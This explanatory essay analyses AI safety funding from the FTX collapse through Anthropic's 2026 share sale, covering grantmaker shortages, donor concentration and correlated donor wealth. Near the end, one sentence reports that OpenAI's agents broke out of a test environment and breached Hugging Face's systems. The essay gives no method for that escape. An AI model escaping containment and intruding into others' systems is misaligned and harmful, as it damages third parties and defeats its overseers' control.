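| Lightcone, June 2023 | $3.7m for a year, plus up to $4m for clawbacks | $3m–$6m | At least $2.96m, spread over two years | FTX |
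| AI Safety Camp, winter 2023–24 | $58,000–$313,000 | At least $28,000 | About $60,000 from the fundraiser | Fewer funders, money frozen after FTX |

The camp's organisers were distressed, but if their own account is right, extra money at the LTFF might not have reached them. They said that the evaluator who had previously assessed them for the LTFF and another funder was too busy this time, and was probably not very interested in most of their projects anyway.

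MATS, a training programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, had about 460 applicants for its summer 2023 round and accepted about 60. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now* lists MATS among the programmes that could use more money to host more fellows, but warns of diminishing returns. The same post reports a $1 million gap at Non-trivial, which works with high-school students. Someone at FAR, a research non-profit, said it could also use more money, but admitted it had managed its cash poorly. This person added that organisations could put savings in funds earning about 5% instead of in accounts earning nothing.

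### Short of money, or short of staff?

In July 2023 the alignment researcher John Wentworth wrote in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* that money had become the main limit on alignment grantmaking within the past month or two. For years before that, grantmakers had told Wentworth that they had money left over after funding everyone promising. Wentworth was not a grantmaker and said that the claim rested mostly on word of mouth. The change was hard to see from outside. The August post *A plea for more funding shortfall transparency* complains that none of the several people its author had asked had described money as a major bottleneck.

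In September, however, Ajeya Cotra, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, reported that all of its teams working on AI were short of staff. Only Cotra focused mainly on technical AI safety there. Cotra (2023) estimated in *New roles on my team* that Open Philanthropy had recommended about $25 million in technical grants in 2022 and a similar sum so far in 2023, and that with more staff this could "pretty readily double or more". The FTX collapse had made the staff shortage worse, because Cotra spent the first months in the job, until late January, on applicants who had lost FTX money.

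Both accounts can be true because the LTFF lacked the money for proposals its managers had read and wanted to fund, while Open Philanthropy could have paid for many more projects but had nobody with time to read the proposals.

McAleese noted in a comment on Wentworth's post that Open Philanthropy had made 53 AI safety grants in 2022, averaging about $1.3 million, while the LTFF had made 135, averaging $38,000. If a small grant takes as long to assess as a large one, an overworked grantmaker can award more than thirty times as much money per hour by sticking to large ones. A shortage of grantmakers' time would therefore first affect individuals and new projects, which tend to need small grants.

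McAleese suggested that the LTFF ask Open Philanthropy for more money. The two were separating at the time, but a more basic obstacle was that Open Philanthropy had other uses for the money. Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy said the matching funds would probably otherwise have gone to its other longtermist grants. Open Philanthropy also had a minimum standard for grants, and one commenter suspected that the LTFF's grants no longer met it.

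Peter Favaloro, who later joined Open Philanthropy's technical grantmaking, agreed that a lack of staff had held Open Philanthropy back too much. But when it tried to find out what it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund. Lawrence Chan, a guest manager at the LTFF, wanted to fund a third to a half of one batch of AI safety applications. Chan was helping to raise money, which gave him a reason to be generous, but the two funders also judged different kinds of project against different bars. The shortage in 2023 was probably worst among modest projects that the LTFF liked and Open Philanthropy would have found only decent. Habryka, also an LTFF manager, said the next $1.3 million would go to some of the best opportunities in the fund's recent history, but he was unsure how valuable funding beyond about $2 million would be.

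### Why the LTFF ran short

The FTX collapse, the first explanation people gave for the LTFF's gap, accounts for only part of it. Much of the gap existed before FTX failed, but the fund's savings had hidden it. In 2022 the fund raised $7.4 million and paid out $12 million, by Linch and calebp's figures, though another of the fund's counts puts its grants that year at about $10 million. It therefore spent $2.6 million to $4.6 million more than it raised, or roughly $220,000 to $380,000 a month. That is about half to 85% of the $450,000 monthly gap it reported in September 2023.

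Smaller donors had also pulled back. Direct donations made up about half of the LTFF's income in 2022, or roughly $310,000 a month. In the summer of 2023, EA Funds expected only $120,000 a month. The comparison exaggerates the fall, because the 2022 average includes December, when people give most. But while the match lasted, each dollar of lost donations cost the fund three dollars, so a return to the 2022 level would have closed most of the gap. EA Funds blamed weak technology shares and cryptocurrencies, and admitted that it had put little time into looking after its donors. Linch and calebp thought FTX mattered more, partly because other longtermist organisations were now competing for the same donations.

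The separation from Open Philanthropy did little damage to the LTFF's income. Open Philanthropy gave the fund about $3 million in 2022, which was 40% of its income, and $3.1 million in 2023. The EAIF relied much more on Open Philanthropy, which provided 84% of its $10 million income in 2022. By mid-September 2023, the EAIF had earned only $1 million in matching money for the next six months.

Meanwhile, one LTFF manager estimated that applications had risen about fivefold over one to two years, with the steepest growth in the last eight months. Many came from participants in the MATS training programme who wanted to continue research they had begun there. OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and layoffs at technology companies drew in others. The promise of FTX money had also encouraged people to enter the field and start projects. The extra applicants probably affected the LTFF more than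 any FTX grants it lost, because institutions other than Open Philanthropy had supplied only about a tenth of its 2022 income.

### The forecast of a 30% fall

In July 2023 McAleese projected that the major EA funders would spend about 30% less on AI safety that year than in 2022. Skoglund and Jona also expected a fall but doubted it would be so large. McAleese had assumed $50 million from Open Philanthropy, but they had counted about $36 million in Open Philanthropy grants by the end of July, which suggested $60 million for the year.

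Open Philanthropy's total was $46 million, lower than either forecast. Adding $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which distributes mainly Jaan Tallinn's money, and $4.3 million from the LTFF gives about $80 million for 2023. For 2022, McAleese's figures are just over $70 million from Open Philanthropy, $32 million from FTX and about $5 million from the LTFF. The SFF gave $18 million across all its causes that year, so the 2022 total for AI safety was somewhere between $107 million and $125 million. Funding therefore fell by between 25% and 36%, about as projected.

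These totals count grants in the year funders awarded them, including large grants paid out over several years, so the money organisations had to spend may not have fallen as steeply. Funding in 2023 was between 14% lower and 7% higher than in 2022 if FTX is left out of the 2022 figure. McAleese estimated that the number of AI safety researchers was growing by about 30% a year.

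## Dependence on one donor and the search for others

Nearly all of the $80 million that the main funders gave to AI safety in 2023 came from Moskovitz, Tuna and Tallinn. The simplest measure of donor concentration is the largest donor's share of a field's funding. Open Philanthropy supplied 57% of the 2023 total, based on figures in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. The share rises to 60% if it includes the roughly two thirds of Open Philanthropy's $3.1 million gift to the LTFF that went to AI safety.

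The same calculation for 2022, with and without FTX, does not clearly confirm the expectation that losing FTX made the field more dependent on Open Philanthropy.

| | Open Philanthropy | SFF | LTFF | FTX | Open Philanthropy's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $70m | up to $18m | $5m | $32m | 56%–65% |
| 2022, leaving out FTX | $70m | up to $18m | $5m | | 75%–93% |
| 2023 | $46m | $30m | $4.3m | | 57% |

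The 2022 shares are ranges because the SFF's $18 million covered all its causes. The lower ends count the whole sum as AI safety funding and are probably more accurate, since most of the SFF's 2023 money went to AI safety.

Without FTX's money, Open Philanthropy's share of 2022 funding would have been about 20 percentage points higher. But by 2023 its share was roughly the same as in 2022 with FTX included. This was partly because Tallinn gave more and partly because Open Philanthropy gave a third less, which lowered its share without making anyone less dependent on it.

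If FTX had kept giving at its 2022 rate of about $75 million a year, and everyone else had given what they did, Open Philanthropy would have provided about 30% of the field's funding in 2023. The collapse left the field about as dependent on Open Philanthropy as it had been before, but about twice as dependent as people had reason to expect.

These shares cover only the major safety funders. McAleese estimates that the safety teams at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture cost about $32 million a year (range $19 million to $54 million). Universities and the US National Science Foundation add roughly $11 million for 2023, and small donors perhaps $2 million. Including this spending lowers Open Philanthropy's share to about 37%. But independent research groups cannot apply for the money companies spend on their own safety teams, so 57% is the better measure of how much these groups depend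 on Open Philanthropy.

### The trouble with one large funder, and the case for it

Every funder misjudges some projects. When one funder supplies most of the money, a good project it rejects has few other sources of funding, and if its view of the whole field is mistaken, the mistake will affect all its grants. If three funders each wrongly reject 30% of good projects, and they judge independently, only about 3% of good projects will be rejected by all three.

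More funders also give a bad project more chances to get funded. If each of the three wrongly accepts 10% of bad projects, about 27% of them will get money from at least one. This is a serious problem mainly when a project does harm, for instance by speeding up the development of dangerous AI, rather than merely wasting its grant. The calculation assumes that the funders judge projects independently, but funders in a small field share advisers, friends and sometimes staff, as Open Philanthropy and EA Funds did until they separated.

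Applicants also adapt to whoever has the money. A commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* who had talked to Bankman-Fried felt reluctant to insult him even after the crash, in case he regained his influence. The commenter also said that friends outside effective altruism see an incentive to flatter any group about to become rich. It is hard to tell from such stories how far researchers change their work to suit a funder. But people who needed next year's salary from a solvent donor were presumably more reluctant to criticise that donor than the commenter was to insult Bankman-Fried after his bankruptcy.

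The case for a large expert funder is mostly about cost, since specialists are expensive and a funder that gives tens of millions of dollars can afford more of them than one that gives $1 million. A large funder can also compare all its grants on a single list, as Karnofsky did in 2023. And it doesn't have to wait for other donors. According to Lightcone Commons, a platform that Lightcone built for groups of donors, each donor would like to be the last to fund a project, because if others pay first, the donor keeps more money for projects nobody else will support. Applicants may also have to rewrite the same proposal for dozens of funders.

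Most of these advantages come from size and expertise, so three or four large funders, each with its own specialists, would keep nearly all of them. Having several funders would also give grantees an alternative, and the lack of one causes most of the dangers. A hundred small donors would not keep these advantages unless they pooled their research, in which case any mistakes in that research would affect them all.

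### Good Ventures' withdrawal

Dependence on one donor also carries the risk that the donor may leave. In June 2024 Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, announced that it would stop supporting "a handful of sub-causes" and by default would not enter new ones in the near term. The cuts came to less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area, and the foundation was not closing any whole programme. It added that the decision did not reflect on the value of the grantees' work.

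Open Philanthropy had planned to give about $700 million in 2023, and 5% of that is $35 million, slightly more than the SFF and the LTFF together spent on AI safety that year. In *An update from Good Ventures*, Berger observed that Moskovitz gave more to Berger's favourite causes than everyone else did, both before and after the change.

Neither Good Ventures nor Open Philanthropy published a list of what they had dropped, according to *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, a forum thread set up to find out. Rethink Priorities, a research group, replied that Good Ventures had stopped funding work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals. Funding for those areas had supported much of the group's work over the previous 18 months. The Navigation Fund, a newer foundation financed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, promised to fund the insect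 welfare work through 2026, but other invertebrate and wild animal projects had no secure funding. Rethink Priorities also thought, more speculatively, that it had lost significant money for research on whether digital systems could be sentient.

The Navigation Fund later agreed to cover the gap in wild animal welfare as well, at least until the end of 2026. The withdrawal therefore did not end that line of work, contrary to what the argument against dependence would predict, but it came close. The rescue also replaced one dominant donor with another whose commitment had an end date. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told the Associated Press that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*).

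The withdrawal also weakens the case for a large expert funder, because the experts did not make the decision. Open Philanthropy's staff could think a grant excellent and still be unable to make it with Good Ventures' money. In October 2025 Berger announced that Good Ventures was again open to work on the moral status of AI systems and to a wider range of proposals in right-of-centre AI policy, but by then sixteen months had passed, a long wait for a small research team.

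### How much of the new money was new

By the autumn of 2023, Skoglund and Jona had listed five grantmaking bodies that started that year. Four were committing a total of $8.5 million to $9.7 million: Lightspeed Grants, Manifund's regranting programme, the Foresight Institute's AI Safety Fund, and Meta Charity Funders, which supports charity-building across all causes. The fifth, the Nonlinear Network, lets projects reach many funders with one application. It drew about 500 applicants but had no budget of its own.

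Skoglund and Jona could not tell how much of the money was additional, but much of it clearly was not. Lightspeed's $5 million came mainly from Tallinn, and McAleese counts it in the SFF's total. If the combined sum includes all of Lightspeed's budget, the other three bodies had between $3.5 million and $4.7 million, at most about a tenth of what Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety that year. The five new funders replaced very little of FTX's money, although their number suggested a broad recovery.

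Tallinn's increase was much larger. The SFF expected to give $30 million to $42 million in 2023, at least $12 million more than the year before. In a 2024 round, it gave over $19 million, more than the $5 million to $15 million it had planned. But Tallinn could not sustain giving on Moskovitz's scale. McAleese puts Tallinn's fortune at about $900 million and Moskovitz's at over $12 billion, so $30 million a year was already more than 3% of Tallinn's fortune.

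Longview, which advises rich donors, had directed over $55 million since 2018. It expected to direct more than $10 million in 2023 and a larger sum in 2024. Longview was more likely to widen the donor base than another small fund, since its clients could include wealthy people who had not supported the field before.

Companies and governments announced bigger sums. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, set up a $10 million safety fund in October 2023, and OpenAI offered another $10 million in grants that December. The National Science Foundation planned to spend $20 million over two years, though $5 million of it came from Open Philanthropy. The British government's £100 million for a new AI taskforce exceeded the combined AI safety grants of Open Philanthropy, the SFF and the LTFF in 2023, but it went to the government's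 own work and did little for non-profits that had lost FTX grants.

In October 2023, traders on the prediction market Manifold estimated a 45% chance that by the end of 2024 a new donor would have given at least $50 million to longtermist or existential-risk work and be likely to keep giving that much each year. McAleese's overview, updated in January 2025, lists no such donor, which suggests that none appeared in time. This is weak evidence, because the overview leaves out the Navigation Fund.

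Longview had roughly estimated that donors it knew about would give an extra $20 million to $100 million to AI safety in 2024. This is harder to check because those donors may have given privately. Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy began supporting other funders at scale in 2024, with "a surprising degree of early success", which at least makes the lower end plausible.

### More money, still concentrated

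Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, expects to direct about $1 billion of Good Ventures' money to AI grants in 2026, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* calls it the biggest funder in the field "by far". For its share to be no more than the 57% it was in 2023, all other funders together would have to give at least about $750 million, roughly 22 times what the SFF and the LTFF together gave in 2023.

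Fortune (2025) reported that Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture and a critic of the field, traced more than $1 billion for work on existential risk from AI to a small circle of donors. The donors named were Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. The total covers several years and includes money from Bankman-Fried, who has been bankrupt since 2022, so it can't be used to determine who funds the field now. It is consistent with other evidence that the field has very few sources of funding.

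Besides making its own grants, Coefficient Giving advises dozens of other AI safety funders, some with billions to give. If those donors follow its advice, a sudden withdrawal by Moskovitz and Tuna would do less damage, but the field would remain just as exposed to Coefficient Giving's errors of judgement. Public advice on becoming a grantmaker is not independent of Coefficient Giving either. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that a shortage of grantmakers may delay much of the new money for years, and discloses that Coefficient Giving is 80,000 Hours' main funder.

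There are smaller efforts elsewhere. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals with Macroscopic Ventures, offers about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. Lightcone Commons tries to coordinate many donors by giving them the same applications and evaluations. When several donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to what each is giving in that round. If a donor giving $4 million and another giving $2 million both want to fund a $300,000 project, they pay $200,000 and $100,000. The platform charges 3%, and evaluators receive another 2%. Splitting the cost removes much of the reason to wait for others to pay. But donors commit nothing in advance and can leave at any time, so applicants cannot count on a second round.

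### Fortunes that rise and fall together

The largest potential source of new money is Anthropic, which sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes three channels through which its shares could reach charity. The table values the shares at $87.64 each, the closing price on 23 November.

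| Source | Value | When the money could move |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which holds 5% of the company | $74bn | No timetable yet |
| Employees' pledged shares, with the company's match | About $70bn | For most, after a lock-up of up to 180 days |
| Seven co-founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | About $118bn | Partly after about 180 days, the rest within a year |

The founders' pledge is the least certain. In its filing, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled amounts, timing or recipients. The pledge's estimated value also rose by over $30 billion in less than a month. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) used the last private share price in October, while Pollard's figure of $112 billion used the flotation price. Manifold traders had put the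 chance of at least one new EA billionaire by the end of 2026 at 86%, and this has happened if any of the seven founders counts as an effective altruist.

This money will go to AI safety only if somebody decides to spend it there. Pollard found that charities working on global health, animal welfare and cash transfers were all preparing for a share. Berger told Semafor in September that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both went public. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* traces the figure to Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. Ransohoff estimated that the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and its employees had about $370 billion for philanthropy. Giving away 10% of that each year would come to $37 billion.

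The estimate rises and falls with share prices. Ransohoff thought the yearly sum could approach $100 billion if valuations doubled and donors gave faster. If valuations fell by 80%, the same 10% would yield $7.4 billion.

Correlated donors are donors who are formally separate but whose wealth rises and falls together. Suppose there are n equal donors whose fortunes are all equally volatile, and the correlation between any two is ρ. Together they are only as steady as a smaller number of independent donors:

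equivalent independent donors = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the fortunes of twenty donors have a correlation of 0.8, they spread financial risk only as well as 1.2 independent donors would, and adding more such donors never raises that number above 1.25. About half of Anthropic's 5,300 employees take part in its donation programme. They may disagree about what to fund, which protects the field from any one person's mistakes. But those whose wealth is mostly Anthropic stock offer little more protection against a fall in its price than a single donor would.

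The older donors' funds also depend partly on the value of AI companies. Moskovitz and Tallinn were both early investors in Anthropic, and Tallinn has said his policy is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. Pollard reports that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. The move deals with the conflict of interest, but the non-profit will still have less to give if the shares fall.

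Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, began a list of questions for an AI safety strategy summit by asking how likely it is that Anthropic, OpenAI and similar companies will lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years (*Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, 2026). One commenter got an estimate of 10% from Claude, Anthropic's model, and would have guessed higher if anything. Chen suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz were heavily exposed to such a loss, in addition to the OpenAI Foundation and the companies' employees. Neither Chen nor the commenter offered a worked-out forecast, but a 10% chance of losing most of a field's funding would justify some preparation.

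Another commenter wondered whether it would matter, since money for AI safety might be worth much less in such a world. That is right if the shares fall because AI has stopped improving. The Next Web argued the reverse, that budgets for checking AI systems could shrink just as the case for checking them grew stronger. Chen suggested this might happen if the government shut Anthropic down in favour of a rival. High interest rates or a price war could also ruin shareholders while the models kept improving. Something similar happened in 2022, when Open Philanthropy lost almost half its assets, cryptocurrency donors pulled back and FTX failed, and OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November.

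### Is this FTX again?

The current situation most resembles early 2022 in the money people expect. People in the field are again planning around a very large sum that nobody has promised to any named recipient, and most of it depends on the price of a single asset. The founders are again sympathetic to the cause, and grantees have reason not to offend them.

Bankman-Fried's giving, however, came from a company that had misused its customers' deposits, which is why the bankruptcy estate could pursue the recipients. Donors who sell Anthropic shares on a stock exchange and give away the proceeds are giving their own money, and nobody would normally be entitled to reclaim it if the share price later fell. The expected money from FTX also went to zero in a week, whereas the three Anthropic channels, worth about $262 billion, would still be worth $52 billion after an 80% fall. That is over six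 times what Coefficient Giving has directed since 2014. The field could survive an Anthropic crash if it had committed only a fraction of the expected sum and the founders kept their pledges when they were poorer.

The new dependence is worse in one respect, because AI safety groups check AI companies but had no role in checking cryptocurrency exchanges. FTX's money therefore did not compromise their main work. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Redwood Research helped to investigate. Redwood had a $36.6 million grant from Coefficient Giving, whose money comes overwhelmingly from Facebook. Berger told Semafor that Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", and in July said of the coming expansion, "I do not expect us to play an overwhelmingly dominant role." If Anthropic's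 shareholders become the main alternative, a group that finds fault with Anthropic could lower the value of its own next grant.

For now, the more ordinary danger is timing. Most employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and some of the founders' shares may stay locked up until November 2027. Many employees will put their shares in donor-advised funds, charitable accounts with no yearly payout requirement, so the money may take even longer to reach a working charity. An organisation that hires now because of the founders' pledges would have less assurance of funding than Kettnaker, who had an award letter in October 2022.
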